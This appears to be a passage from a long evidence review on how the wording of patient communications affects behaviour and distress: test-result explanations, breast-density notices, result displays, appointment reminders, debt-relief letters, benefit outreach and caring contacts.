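In August 2024 Vanderbilt added text to the results of the common tests that had been producing the most messages, to try to answer patients' questions before they asked. Each result now came with a description of the test, a basic interpretation with a picture of the normal range, and a note that someone from the clinic would follow up if the result was concerning or needed action. Specialists in health literacy wrote the text with doctors and laboratory staff.

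The descriptions made almost no difference to how often patients sent messages. Over the year, patients sent a message within 24 hours for 17.5% of the results they viewed before the change and 17.3% of those they viewed after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate fell by 0.8 percentage points for tests ordered in primary care. It rose by 2.1 points for infection tests ordered elsewhere, perhaps because one description had to cover many different tests. The text also discouraged patients from phoning, which may have led some to send a message instead.

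The 17.4% is too high as an estimate of how often a result prompts a message. Patients also sent a message within 24 hours for 6.8% of the results they had not opened, and those messages were presumably about something else. People who don't open results may use the portal less, so unrelated messages could follow more than 6.8% of opened results. The study also counted results rather than messages, so one message sent after a blood count and a thyroid test could be counted twice.

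The researchers didn't ask patients whether the text had helped. It could have made results clearer or less frightening without changing how many people wrote to the clinic.

### Uncertainty or engagement

Lustria and colleagues argue that when patients return to a result, send messages or book appointments, they are often trying to settle a question that the result left open, such as whether a doctor has seen it. An earlier paper, *Direct Release of Test Results to Patients Increases Patient Engagement* (Pillemer, Anhang Price and colleagues, 2016), presents similar behaviour favourably, as engagement. In the large health system it studied, patients who viewed automatically released results made more office visits and phone calls than those whose results a clinician released. But one woman interviewed for the study had seen an abnormal result on a weekend, thought she had cancer, and was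 reassured only when she reached her doctor on the next working day. In a log, her call would look the same as one from a patient who is calmly managing an illness.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, reviewed 366 studies, some of which link messaging to better care for diabetes and high blood pressure. In one study that Lustria and colleagues cover, patients who used the portal's laboratory feature missed fewer appointments than similar patients who didn't use the portal. These studies compare people who chose to use a portal with people who did not, so the links may arise because organised patients are more likely to use portals and also to keep appointments and manage their health.

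The Vanderbilt data are evidence against two simple versions of the uncertainty explanation. Patients wrote after 10.4% of sensitive results and 16.1% of routine ones, whereas we would expect the reverse if they mostly wrote because the news might be grave. The added text did not reduce messaging, though we would expect it to if patients mostly wrote because they didn't know what a test was for.

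A third version fits better, in which patients want to know whether their own doctor has looked at the result and whether anything needs to change. They can't learn either from a general explanation. In interviews that Lustria and colleagues summarise, patients found a doctor's comment reassuring when it confirmed that the doctor had reviewed the result and that they didn't need to do anything. Vanderbilt's text told patients they would hear back only if there was a problem. If Ruth heard nothing after reading such a note, she couldn't tell whether her result was fine or nobody had read it.

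In *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation*, an interview study published in 2026, some general practitioners also said that online results led to more uncertainty and more requests for clarification than results they delivered themselves. Others found online results quicker, and one doctor liked that patients had less chance to talk back.

Uncertainty therefore probably explains a good many messages, but the share is unknown because the Vanderbilt researchers didn't read them. They counted "Has anyone looked at this?" the same as "Can I stop the tablets now?" Reading a few hundred messages would help, as would asking the senders how they felt. Suresh and colleagues came close to the second when they matched patients' answers about anxiety to hospital records, but they don't report whether the anxious patients wrote more often.

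The wider research can't fill this gap yet. Lustria and colleagues assessed the risk of bias in each of their 39 studies and excluded those too flawed to interpret, but found that researchers rarely used validated measures and defined understanding and engagement too differently for the results to be combined. Only 12 of the studies measured comprehension or behaviour objectively. Many relied on patients' self-reports or on hypothetical test results, which couldn't frighten participants much, and few followed patients for long. The log studies provide stronger evidence on behaviour, but much of the evidence on messaging comes from one hospital, Vanderbilt.

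### Who does not look

In the same records, viewing rates differed by race. In Bhalla and colleagues' study of cancer patients, 33% of Black patients viewed their laboratory results after release, compared with 51% of White patients and 58% of Asian patients. The gaps were smaller but followed the same order in Vanderbilt's 2024 data. Based on counts published by Steitz and colleagues, Black patients opened 69% of their results, White patients 84% and Asian patients 88%.

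Language made at least as much difference. English speakers opened 82% of their results, Spanish speakers 67%, and speakers of other languages 58%. During the hospital's earlier study of refreshing, the portal was available only in English and Spanish, so a patient who reads Arabic or Vietnamese would have had to use it in a second language. Patients with commercial insurance opened 88% of their results and those on Medicaid 80%. People aged 85 or over opened 67%, compared with 87% among those aged 35 to 49. Uninsured patients opened 27% of their results in 2024 but 72% in the hospital's data from the two previous years, so their figures are too inconsistent to use.

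Broad categories can hide large differences in portal use. *Examining Whether Patient Portal and Video Visit Use Differs by Race* covers people aged 65 to 85 in an American health system in 2020. Compared with Chinese patients, Filipino patients were 17% less likely to have viewed a laboratory result online, and Korean patients 14% less likely. Among Black patients aged 76 to 85, 49% had viewed one, compared with 87% of White patients aged 65 to 75. Portal use may also depend on where people live. In *Patterns and predictors of cancer‐specific patient health portal usage*, a 2021 study of nearly 6,000 cancer patients, rural patients had half the odds of using the portal at all.

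Some of the gap arises before there is any result to read. *Progress and Persistent Disparities in Patient Access to Electronic Health Information* (Richwine, 2023) reports that 81% of White people in a 2022 national survey said a health care provider had offered them online access to their records, compared with 73% of Black people and 62% of Hispanic people. Clinicians had also encouraged a smaller share of Black and Hispanic people than of White people to use a portal. Lustria and colleagues think such barriers, along with poor internet connections and distrust of institutions, explain the gaps better than a lack of interest does.

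The Mayo figures on speed are consistent with that view. Among outpatients who opened a radiology report within a day, Black patients took a median of 1.4 hours and White patients 1.1, a difference of about 18 minutes. People who use the portal seem about equally keen to see their results.

### How the gaps bias surveys of portal users

A survey of portal users includes only patients who were offered an account, set it up, opened a result and answered the questionnaire. Each of these steps can exclude more of the people who find the portal hardest to use.

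At Vanderbilt, Black patients and people whose main language wasn't English made up a smaller share at each stage, from receiving test results to opening them to being in a survey sample. Black patients received 12.8% of the results in the 2024 data, accounted for 10.8% of those that patients opened, and made up 7.9% of the sample in the hospital's 2025 survey on anxiety. For people whose main language wasn't English, the shares were 2.1%, 1.6% and 0.9%. The comparison is imperfect because the first two figures in each set count results and the last counts people.

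Leaving out people who don't use portals also makes differences between patients look smaller. In the national survey that Richwine and colleagues analysed, 82% of college graduates with recent test results had viewed results in a portal, compared with 36% of people who hadn't finished high school, a gap of 46 percentage points. Among people who had used a portal in the past year, the gap was about half as large (94.5% compared with 71.8%).

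The headline figures also depend on who is counted. In that survey, the share of patients who saw a result before hearing from a clinician rises from 58% to 76% when only portal users are included. Jemar Bather and colleagues used answers from 4,982 people in the same survey and got 68.6%, according to HealthDay's *more than 2 in 3 patients view test results before their doctor*.

It's harder to tell whether surveys of portal users overstate or understate distress. Some people may avoid the portal because they expect bad news or know they won't understand it, in which case the surveys understate how upsetting immediate release would be across all patients. Others may not look because their doctor always phones, and they may be content. Someone who never opens a result can't be upset by reading it alone, but she may go without treatment if the clinic assumes she has seen it, and a survey of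 portal users would miss both outcomes.

Researchers can give more weight to the few Spanish speakers who reply, but this solves the problem only if those people resemble the ones who are missing. Spanish speakers who comfortably use a portal and fill in questionnaires poorly represent those who have never managed to log in.

Hospitals would face the same bias if they used portal activity to decide whom to help. Steitz and colleagues suggest that staff could use logs to identify and support worried patients while they are still waiting for results. But Spanish speakers had 40% lower odds than English speakers of refreshing often for routine results, and patients aged 85 or over had 39% lower odds than the youngest adults. Guo and colleagues found that people with limited English, low health literacy or poor internet access also send fewer messages. A clinic that phoned the patients who refreshed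 or wrote most would reach some very anxious people but would tend to miss equally worried patients who never logged in.

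## Trials of wording in result letters, appointment reminders and bills

Randomised trials can separate distress at the news from distress at the message, because chance decides who gets which version. In *Impact of population based breast density notification*, Nickel, Ormiston-Smith and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned women in Queensland, Australia, to receive different versions of the letter sent after routine breast screening.

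All the women in the trial had dense breasts, meaning a high proportion of glandular and fibrous tissue compared with fat. Density increases the risk of breast cancer and can hide small tumours on a mammogram. According to the University of Sydney's *Breast density notification increases levels of confusion and anxiousness among women* (2025), 25% to 40% of women have denser breasts.

### Telling women they have dense breasts

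Between September 2023 and July 2024, the researchers assigned 3,107 women aged 40 or over to three groups of similar size. The control group got the usual results letter, which didn't mention breast density. The second group's letter added that the woman had dense breasts and came with written information about what this meant. The third group got the same notice with a link to a video. The analysis covers the 2,401 women who remained in the trial eight weeks after screening. About 23% had dropped out, nearly the same share in each group, so dropouts probably don't explain the results.

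BMJ Group's *Telling women as part of mammography screening that they have dense breasts* (2025) reports that 20.8% of women who got the notice with written information and 20.5% of those who got it with a video felt anxious, compared with 18% of the control group. The notice also left more women confused about what to do, with 11.5% of the written-information group and 9% of the video group confused, compared with 2.7% of the control group.

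The published odds ratios for anxiety are 1.30 with written information (95% interval 1.08 to 1.57) and 1.28 with the video (1.07 to 1.54). For confusion they are 1.92 (1.58 to 2.33) and 1.76 (1.46 to 2.13). These don't match the percentages, which would give a ratio of about 4.7 for confusion in the written group. This is probably because the women had four answers to choose from. Gram, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosocial Impact of Breast Density Notification Through Breast Cancer Screening*, reproduce the anxiety item, which asked how far women agreed, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", that the letter had made them feel anxious. A ratio that reflects every shift between those answers can differ considerably from one that only compares women who felt anxious with those who didn't.

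The control group's 18% anxiety rate matters as much as the increase, because the letter those women received reported a normal mammogram and left density out. If the researchers had surveyed only women who got the notice, they would have found that about 21% were anxious and might have attributed all of that anxiety to the notice.

*Breast density notification heightens anxiety*, a trade-press account of the trial, reports that women who got the notice scored higher on a test of knowledge about density. But they didn't feel better informed to make decisions about their breast health, and those in the video group felt slightly less informed than the control group (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.66 to 0.97). The notice may have raised questions for women who had never heard of density.

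The researchers had written the explanations at about the reading level of a 13-year-old, so difficult wording probably doesn't account for the result. Using text or video also made little difference, but this was a weak test of video because only 6.3% of the women who got the link watched the whole video. Most people who are sent a link meant to calm them will probably not use it.

### What the women planned and what they did

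In the control group, 12.9% of women planned to talk to their general practitioner about the results, compared with 22.8% in the written group and 19.4% in the video group. The relative risk ratios, which are similar to odds ratios but suit questions with more than two answers, were 2.08 (interval 1.59 to 2.73) for the written group and 1.71 (1.31 to 2.25) for the video group.

Few women planned to have an extra scan: 1.5% of the control group, 2.7% of the written group and 3.2% of the video group. The groups differed more in the share of women who neither planned a scan nor ruled one out, which was about 7% in the control group, 18% in the written group and 15% in the video group. Many of these women seem to have left the decision to their doctor.

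A year after screening, the groups did not differ in how many women had seen a general practitioner or had extra scans, according to *Cancer screening* (Nickel, 2026), a conference abstract that gives no figures. Some of the women who planned a visit may have calmed down, and others may have been unable to get or afford an appointment. Either way, the plans they reported at eight weeks poorly predicted what they did, which is a reason for caution about every experiment that measures only what people intend.

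Nickel also reports that anxiety and confusion were still higher among the notified women at 12 months. If the later questionnaire used the same item, though, a woman could agree that the letter had made her anxious even if she no longer felt anxious. The researchers plan another questionnaire at 27 months.

The trial has weaknesses that matter especially for vulnerable people. Only 12,183 of the 39,422 women invited agreed to take part, and few of them came from non-English-speaking backgrounds. A letter that confused one in nine of these women might confuse a larger share of women who struggle with its language.

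### Glad to know, and frightened

Gram and colleagues interviewed 19 women from the trial who had said the notice letter made them anxious. The women were 42 to 78 years old, and most had never heard of breast density. All 19 said they were pleased to have been told.

The letter had also alarmed all of them, though some only mildly. Wendy, 54, thought she had cancer and was going to die. Janet, 62, was relieved to read that the mammogram was clear, until she reached the part about density. "You don't know whether you need to panic or not," she said. Carol, 65, wondered whether her breasts had suddenly become dense or had always been that way, in which case she had been wrong to trust her earlier results. For Jenny, 43, whose mother had died of breast cancer, the letter changed little, because she already expected to get the disease.

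These women would count as satisfied in a survey of preferences but as harmed in a survey of feelings, as would the portal users who had been upset by a result and still wanted the next one immediately.

In *Reply* (June 2026), Gram, Houssami and colleagues answered critics who had questioned their anxiety item and their choice to interview only anxious women. They accepted that the interviews don't represent everyone who was screened and said they had never set out to measure clinical anxiety. They argued that standard anxiety questionnaires are less sensitive to such subtle reactions. That is reasonable, but the item can't show whether any woman was anxious enough to lose sleep or need treatment.

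### When there is no clear next step

Since September 2024, every US mammography facility has had to tell patients whether their breasts are dense (Attobrah, 2026, *Dense Breasts on Your Mammogram Report?*). According to The Cancer Letter's *Two years after FDA's breast density notification rule* (2026), 38 million patients have received a dense-breast notice, and there is still no standard for what should follow. If American women reacted as the Queensland women did, the notice made about a million of them anxious.

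Ultrasound and MRI scans can find cancers that a mammogram misses in dense breasts. But according to the University of Sydney's account, researchers have little good evidence on whether the extra scans save lives, and women usually have to pay for them. The American task force on preventive care also finds too little evidence on extra scans, as Gounder (2026) reports in *HHS breast cancer screening plan*. A woman who takes the letter to her doctor may therefore get no firm advice, or may have to pay for more scans.

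The best argument for still telling women they have dense breasts is that a clear mammogram is less reliable for them, and they may rely on it too much if nobody says so. Carol said she would now go to a doctor sooner if something seemed wrong. That could lead to an earlier diagnosis, but the results so far don't cover whether it does. Several women also planned to examine their breasts more often, though Gram and colleagues point out that there is only weak evidence that self-examination helps.

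Nickel told the University of Sydney that causing confusion and worry "is not a good outcome", and she wants governments to work out what doctors can offer before expanding notification. Her argument is less persuasive the more one values knowing something for its own sake. The 19 women valued this highly, but they had already been told when they answered, so they could only imagine not knowing.

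Ruth's kidney result is different because a better message could include advice on what to do about it. Senders can't pass on advice they don't have, so careful wording probably helps most when a next step exists and the patient doesn't know what it is.

The Queensland trial can't confirm this because it didn't compare a finding that had a clear next step with one that didn't. A trial could make that comparison by sending some women the notice with an offer of a free scan, and others the notice alone.

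### Marking the level at which a number matters

Most portals show a result beside the normal range, so a patient can see that her number is outside it but not whether the gap is trivial. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy they called a harm anchor. They drew each result on a line and added a second mark, well outside the normal range, with the label "many doctors are not concerned until here".

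The researchers asked 1,618 American adults to imagine viewing their own results for three blood tests: platelets, which help blood to clot; ALT, a liver enzyme; and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Each person saw a result slightly outside the normal range and then a more extreme one. Some saw the harm anchor, while others saw a plain line, a line divided into coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", or a line whose colour changed gradually.

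For the mildly abnormal ALT result, 55.8% of people who saw the plain line said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital, compared with 34.7% of those who saw the harm anchor. For creatinine, the figures were 56.7% and 35.2%. Urgency ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, fell from 4.00 to 3.08 for ALT and from 4.09 to 3.52 for creatinine. The anchor did not significantly change how urgent people found the extreme results, so it doesn't seem to have made them complacent about dangerous ones.

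The anchor made little difference for platelet results (50.0% against 44.2%, which could be chance). The researchers suggest this is because even a fairly small drop below the normal platelet range matters, so there is a smaller gap between "abnormal" and "worrying" for the anchor to show.

Deciding where to put the mark is harder. The researchers chose a creatinine of 3.0 after consulting clinicians, but they accept that doctors may disagree and that the right level depends on the patient. A creatinine of 2.2 may be nothing new for someone whose kidneys have worked at that level for years, but it could mean that the kidneys are failing quickly in someone whose last result was 1.0. If that second patient read that many doctors wouldn't be concerned, she might wait to seek care. A system could reduce this risk by checking earlier results before placing the mark.

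People in the experiment were also reacting to imaginary results and reporting only what they would do. The Queensland women's plans to see a doctor led to no measurable change in visits, and Vanderbilt's explanations of real results barely changed how often patients wrote. Vanderbilt's text had no harm anchor, so it doesn't test the idea directly, but the finding does suggest that a drop of 20 percentage points in imagined urgent calls would be much smaller in a real clinic.

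### Displays that alarm too much or too little

Evidence on showing test results with coloured blocks is mixed. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a 2024 systematic review, recommends horizontal bars with coloured blocks, partly because they might reduce concern about nearly normal results. But in Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the blocks were no more calming than a plain line. In Scherer and colleagues' study of blood sugar results, summarised in *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, people found coloured blocks more discouraging than a simpler line or a table. Compared with a table of numbers, blocks may help people judge how serious a result is but still discourage them more.

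The same review covers a trial by Morrow and colleagues with 144 older adults. Those who saw graphics rated low-risk results as more serious than did those who got an explanation in words or on video. In another study, patients found the phrase "not optimal" alarming and preferred neutral explanations placed next to the number. Fraccaro and colleagues tried three displays on 20 kidney transplant patients, and none made them significantly better at judging their risk.

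Patients can also be too calm about abnormal results. In an experiment with 1,817 American adults, only 51% noticed that a clearly raised blood sugar result in a standard table was outside the normal range. When Monkman and colleagues showed 24 people a graph of potassium results with one value out of range, only two said they would seek urgent follow-up. A display that lowered everyone's concern would make these mistakes more common.

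*The effect of adding visual summaries to data visualizations*, a 2026 study of blood pressure displays, sets a better standard. It holds that no amount of worry is objectively correct, but that a good display helps people worry more when their readings are out of range and less when they aren't. By that standard, the harm anchor did well for two of the three tests, because it lowered concern about the mild results without changing concern about the extreme ones.

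### Reminders that mention costs or other patients

Researchers have run much larger trials of appointment reminders. *Stating Appointment Costs in SMS Reminders Reduces Missed Hospital Appointments* (Hallsworth, Berry and colleagues, 2015) reports two trials at a group of London hospitals, of 10,111 and 9,848 appointments. A computer randomly assigned each appointment one of four texts, which went out five days ahead.

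*It's how you say it* (Berliner Senderey, Kornitzer and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of nine reminder texts at 14 Israeli hospitals run by Clalit, the country's largest health care organisation. The trial covered about 161,600 reminders between December 2018 and March 2019. The table gives the share of appointments that patients missed without cancelling.

| Trial | What the text added | Missed |
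|---|---|---|
| London, first trial | Nothing (existing text) | 11.1% |
| | The phone number for cancelling | 9.8% |
| | Nine out of ten people attend | 10.0% |
| | A missed appointment costs the NHS about £160 | 8.4% |
| London, second trial | A missed appointment costs the NHS about £160 | 8.2% |
| | Not attending wastes NHS money | 9.9% |
| | Please be fair to others who are waiting | 10.7% |
| | The hospital will record a missed appointment | 9.6% |
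| Israel | Nothing (existing text) | 21.1% |
| | Most patients confirm in advance | 17.7% |
| | Join the national effort to shorten waits | 17.8% |
| | Your family will be pleased | 15.6% |
| | A missed appointment costs about 200 shekels | 15.3% |
| | Missing it delays treatment for people who need it | 14.2% |

The remaining three Israeli texts, including one that gave the clinic, date and time, did no better than the existing text. The Israeli percentages are more trustworthy than the odds ratios published with them, because the ratio for the family text, 0.77, lies outside its confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.82. In London, the text that mentioned £160 cut missed appointments by about a quarter (odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.61 to 0.89), and it did about as well in the second trial.

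An appeal to other patients' needs worked best in Israel and worst in the second London trial. The wording differed, and the Israeli texts had a link for cancelling, while Londoners had to phone. Whatever the reason, a hospital can't assume that a sentence that worked elsewhere will work on its own patients.

Missed appointments can fall without more patients seeing a doctor. In the first London trial, attendance was 78.9% with the £160 text and 77.6% with the existing one, a difference that could be due to chance. In Israel, the text about delaying other people's treatment, which the researchers designed to evoke guilt, raised cancellations from 17.2% to 26.3%. The paper defines the cancellation rate in two ways, as a share of all reminders and as a share of the people who clicked the link. Attendance would have fallen by about two percentage points under the first definition and risen by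 about one under the second.

A hospital can offer a cancelled appointment to someone else, so it gains whether the patient rebooked or decided that other people needed the appointment more. The second possibility is worrying if the people most easily made to feel guilty are also ill, anxious or poor.

### No measure of distress

Neither team measured how the texts made people feel. Hallsworth and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to believe, from their outcome data, that harm had occurred, but those data recorded only whether patients attended, cancelled or did not turn up. Clalit's ethics board exempted the Israeli trial from individual consent after deciding that the texts posed no harm. In May 2019 Clalit adopted the guilt text for all its outpatient clinics, which handle more than three million appointments a year. Berliner Senderey and colleagues noted that the change might have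 unintended consequences, such as lower satisfaction with clinics or doctors.

The trials can't establish that the texts are harmless or show which wording is kindest, because they didn't ask anyone about the unpleasant feeling the texts were designed to produce. The texts may well be harmless to nearly everyone, since one sentence about other patients is a small thing that most people probably forget.

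Researchers could easily have asked patients whether the messages made them anxious. If a text raised anxiety by as much as the Queensland notice did, from 18% to 20.8%, they would need about 3,100 replies for each version to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Clalit sent each version to roughly 18,000 people, so about one in six would have had to answer a single question. Vanderbilt got back nearly one in five of its feedback forms. The replies would still be useful even though the people most upset by a reminder might be the least likely to answer.

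In *Preferences for Personalized Text Message Appointment Reminders Among Outpatients*, Hsiao, Chuang and colleagues (2026) showed 1,095 adults in Taiwan six reminders and asked which they preferred. Nearly half (47.5%) chose a text warning that people who miss three appointments lose the right to book remotely, and 31.1% chose a plain reminder. Only 5.5% chose a text about the effect on other patients, and 4.4% chose one about trouble for staff.

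The warning's popularity is less surprising given that only 21 of the 1,095 respondents had missed three or more appointments in the past three months, so the threat hardly applied to most of them. Someone who keeps missing appointments because of depression might read it differently. The respondents were also mostly women with degrees who had found the survey online. Hsiao and colleagues intend to use the texts in a randomised trial, which would be a good opportunity to ask about patients' feelings as well as measure attendance.

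Wording is only one way to improve a reminder. Hasvold and Wootton (2011) reviewed 29 studies in *Use of telephone and SMS reminders to improve attendance at hospital appointments* and found that automated reminders cut missed appointments by 29%, while phone calls from staff cut them by 39%.

### Letters that cancel a medical debt

*The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a letter cancelling a medical bill eases the distress that bills can cause. It reports two experiments with a charity that buys unpaid medical debts cheaply and forgives them. Between 2018 and 2020, the experiments cancelled debts with a face value of $169 million for 83,401 people in the United States.

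The experiment that measured mental health used debts about a year old that the hospital was about to sell to a debt collector. The charity bought a random selection of them and cancelled the debts of 14,377 people, who had owed $1,321 on average. It sent each person two letters with the news. The collector pursued another 61,496 people for their debts as usual. The researchers later surveyed 2,888 people from the two groups, using the PHQ-8 to measure depression.

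Depression was 3.2 percentage points more common among people whose debts the charity had cancelled. The difference could be chance (p = 0.097, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if relief had no effect). The 95% confidence interval is more informative because it rules out an improvement of more than 0.6 points. The median prediction among experts the researchers surveyed was an improvement of 7 points. Anxiety, stress and general health didn't improve detectably either.

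This comparison cannot show whether the letters helped or harmed people, because it measures the whole package. One group got debt relief and two letters, and was spared calls from the collector about that debt. None of this applied to the other group. The result would be equally consistent with a comforting letter and a useless one. The letters might also have reminded people of a debt they had stopped thinking about, offsetting some benefit from the relief. To isolate the effect of the letters, researchers would have to cancel everyone's debt and vary how, or whether, people heard about it.

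People who got debt relief were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have another unpaid medical bill go to collections, mostly because they paid less of what they still owed. Kluender and colleagues suggest that recipients may have expected more relief or been confused about how much the charity had cancelled. If confusion was the cause, a letter listing the bills they still owed might have prevented some of it.

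The experiment also began late, because hospitals typically pursue patients themselves for eight to 24 months before selling a debt. People in both groups had probably received many bills and reminders by then. A year-old debt that nobody expects to collect may matter less to a patient than the first bill after an operation. The researchers point out that the relief may also have been too small to help people who had other debts.

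Earlier surveys had found that people with medical debt tend to have worse mental health. In one national survey that Kluender and colleagues cite, 63% of households with such debt had cut spending on food and clothing, and 48% had used up most or all of their savings. These figures don't show how much of the hardship comes from the bills. Illness can cause both debt and depression, and depression may make it harder to work, pay or argue with a hospital.

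Helping people before they are billed seems more promising. In an Oregon experiment, giving low-income adults public health insurance reduced the rate of depression by 9 percentage points. But insurance also pays for treatment, including treatment for depression, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from receiving fewer bills.

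## Trials of adding a person to a letter

The medical debt experiment couldn't separate the effect of the letters from the effect of the relief. In a Pennsylvania experiment with a cleaner comparison, two groups of older people got almost the same letter about food assistance. The main difference was how much help they received if they called the number on it.

In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied why eligible people don't claim SNAP, the American programme that helps people on low incomes buy groceries. In 2012, 42% of eligible older people received it, compared with 83% of eligible people of all ages.

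### A letter, and a letter with a helper

The researchers worked with Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit that helps people claim benefits. They identified 31,888 people aged 60 or over who had Medicaid, and so probably qualified for SNAP, but weren't receiving it. They randomly divided these people into three groups. The first group was not contacted. The second got a letter from the head of the state's human services department, which began "Good news!", used simple words and gave the department's phone number. Most of those who hadn't called eight weeks later got a reminder postcard. The third group got nearly the same letter and postcard, but with the non-profit's number.

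The non-profit's staff asked callers about their income and expenses, filled in the application, advised them which documents to find, and dealt with the state's questions afterwards. Callers who went on to apply spent an average of 47 minutes on the phone. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite an estimate that applying for SNAP takes about five hours.

The table shows what had happened nine months after the first letter.

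| | No contact | Letter | Letter and helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the number in the letter | – | 28.9% | 30.1% |
| Applied for SNAP | 7.7% | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| Enrolled in SNAP | 5.8% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| Average monthly benefit of those who enrolled | $146 | $115 | $101 |

Of every 1,000 people, 58 enrolled with no contact, 105 with a letter, and 176 with a letter and a helper. The letter added 47 enrolments and the helper another 71.

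About the same share of people called after each letter, so the helper's advantage came from what happened on the phone. Among callers, 45% enrolled if they reached a helper and 23% if they reached the department. The state rejected about a quarter of applications in every group, which suggests that helpers mainly got more people to apply and did less to improve each application's chance of approval.

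People who got only a letter could still call and speak to someone at the department. Those who didn't call enrolled at about the same rate as people who had heard nothing, so the letter's 47 enrolments probably came through phone calls too. The experiment therefore compares an ordinary office line with a person who fills in the form. The letter might have achieved much less without a phone number, or with one that didn't work in practice, as happened to benefit claimants in Florida when the phone system blocked their calls.

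The letter cost about $1 per person, and the letter with a helper about $7. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo estimate that each extra enrolment cost about $20 with the letter and $60 with the helper. The $60 average includes people who would have enrolled with the letter alone. The 71 enrolments that only the helper added cost about $85 each. New enrollees received about $1,300 a year on average, so the helper still looks like good value.

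### Who the letter and the helper reached

Both approaches mainly drew in people who were slightly better off than those who enrolled without prompting. The average SNAP benefit, which falls as income rises, was lower in both groups that got letters. Enrollees in those groups also had fewer chronic illnesses, and more of them were white.

The helpers still brought in many people with very low incomes. Of the 71 enrolments they added per 1,000 people, roughly 39 were for more than the minimum benefit. The other 32 or so were for the minimum of $16 a month, which some people may not have thought worth applying for without help.

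Offering a helper worked especially well for people aged 80 or over. About 4 per 1,000 enrolled with no contact, 13 with a letter alone, and 25 with a letter offering a helper. It worked less well for people whose main language wasn't English. About 3 per 1,000 of them enrolled with no contact and 5 with either letter. These counts come from rounded percentages, so a small gain from the helper might not show up. People could only learn about the helper from the letter, so someone who couldn't read it was unlikely to get help.

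About 70% of the people who got either letter never called. The post office returned fewer than 1% of the letters, so most presumably arrived. The people who didn't call were sicker than those who did, and their health care had cost an average of $13,656 in the previous year, compared with $7,316 for callers. More of the non-callers had a main language other than English (5%, compared with 3% of callers), and they would probably have received slightly more from SNAP. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo leave open whether some other approach would have reached them.

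Staff could telephone people instead of waiting for them to call. In Hasvold and Wootton's review of appointment reminders, phone calls from staff reduced missed appointments more than automated reminders did, but the patients already had an appointment and probably recognised the hospital's name. Someone who ignores official letters may also ignore calls from a number they don't know.

### How much a letter can do without a helper

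In the largest trial of a letter alone, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, wrote to 3.9 million households that had paid a tax penalty for not having health insurance. *Does Having Health Insurance Coverage Reduce Mortality?*, a summary of the trial by the research foundation NIHCM, reports that households were randomly assigned to receive a letter (86%) or to a control group (14%), which would be roughly 630,000 households.

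*Health Insurance and Mortality* (Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin, 2021) found that the letters increased insurance coverage over the next two years and reduced deaths among middle-aged adults. Presumably the letters saved lives by leading people to get insurance, which paid for treatment. Deaths in middle age are rare, so a trial the size of Pennsylvania's could easily have missed the same effect.

No group in the IRS trial got a helper, so we can't tell how many more people would have found insurance with one. The letters came from a tax agency and went to people who had recently paid it a penalty, so they could have frightened many recipients. The trial would still have counted as a success, because it relied on official records of insurance and deaths, which don't show whether people were frightened.

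Two other trials that Finkelstein and Notowidigdo discuss suggest that a helper matters more in some programs than in others. In one, letters to low-income people who had filed tax returns raised claims for a tax credit by 22 percentage points, more than the letter and helper together achieved in Pennsylvania. In the other, giving low-income school leavers information about financial aid for college had no detectable effect, but adding help with the application raised college enrolment by 8 percentage points.

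The results likely differed because the students had more left to do after reading the information. They still had to apply for aid, while the taxpayers had already filed a return. This is a guess, because the trials also differed in the money at stake and the people involved. If it is right, a letter is often enough when the next step is easy, and a helper is worth paying for when it is a long form.

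A cheap reminder can also raise enrolment, though by less than a helper does. In Pennsylvania, 11.2% of people enrolled when the standard letter was followed by a postcard, which cost about 35 cents, compared with 9.2% when it wasn't.

### Short messages to people at risk of suicide

Unlike letters about groceries and insurance, "caring contacts" don't ask people to do anything. Health services send these short messages for months to people who have recently been at risk of suicide. *Adapting Caring Contacts for Veterans*, a pilot study in an emergency department, reproduces the wording of its cards, one of which includes the lines "We are thinking of you. We are here if you need us." Each patient got the same words on the same schedule, starting a week after leaving the department.

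Jerome Motto, an American psychiatrist, developed the method in the 1970s. His letters were typed from a standard form and sometimes only two sentences long, but the researcher who signed them had spoken at length with the patient during the crisis. Motto and Bostrom (2001) tested them on adults who had left a psychiatric hospital and refused or dropped out of further treatment. Significantly fewer of those who got letters died by suicide, according to *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* (2024).

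Later studies have mostly failed to repeat that result. In *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention*, Luxton, Smolenski and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,318 psychiatric inpatients to receive either 13 emails over two years or usual care. Ten people in the email group died, three of them by suicide, and 14 died in the usual-care group. There were so few deaths that the trial could have missed a real benefit.

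Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024), in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, studied a far larger programme. The US Department of Veterans Affairs mailed nine cards over a year to veterans who had contacted its crisis line. Each veteran was randomly assigned to get cards signed by either a clinician or a fellow veteran. Among the 94,310 veterans in the main analysis, 7.6% of those sent cards from a clinician attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.4% of those sent cards from a fellow veteran, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

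Neither signatory had met the veterans, so the trial compared two strangers. Reger and colleagues suggest this may have made the cards less effective, since earlier trials had used messages from someone the patient knew. The lack of a prior relationship could also explain why the signature made no difference. In interviews, many veterans couldn't remember who had sent the cards, although they described in detail how the cards made them feel.

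The researchers had no randomised group without cards, so they compared 87,926 card recipients with similar veterans who had received none, many of whom had called before the programme began. About 7.7% of the recipients and 7.8% of the others attempted suicide. After adjustment, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in two groups, was 1.02 (interval 0.95 to 1.09). If the comparison was fair, the cards are unlikely to have cut attempts by more than about 5% or raised them by more than about 9%.

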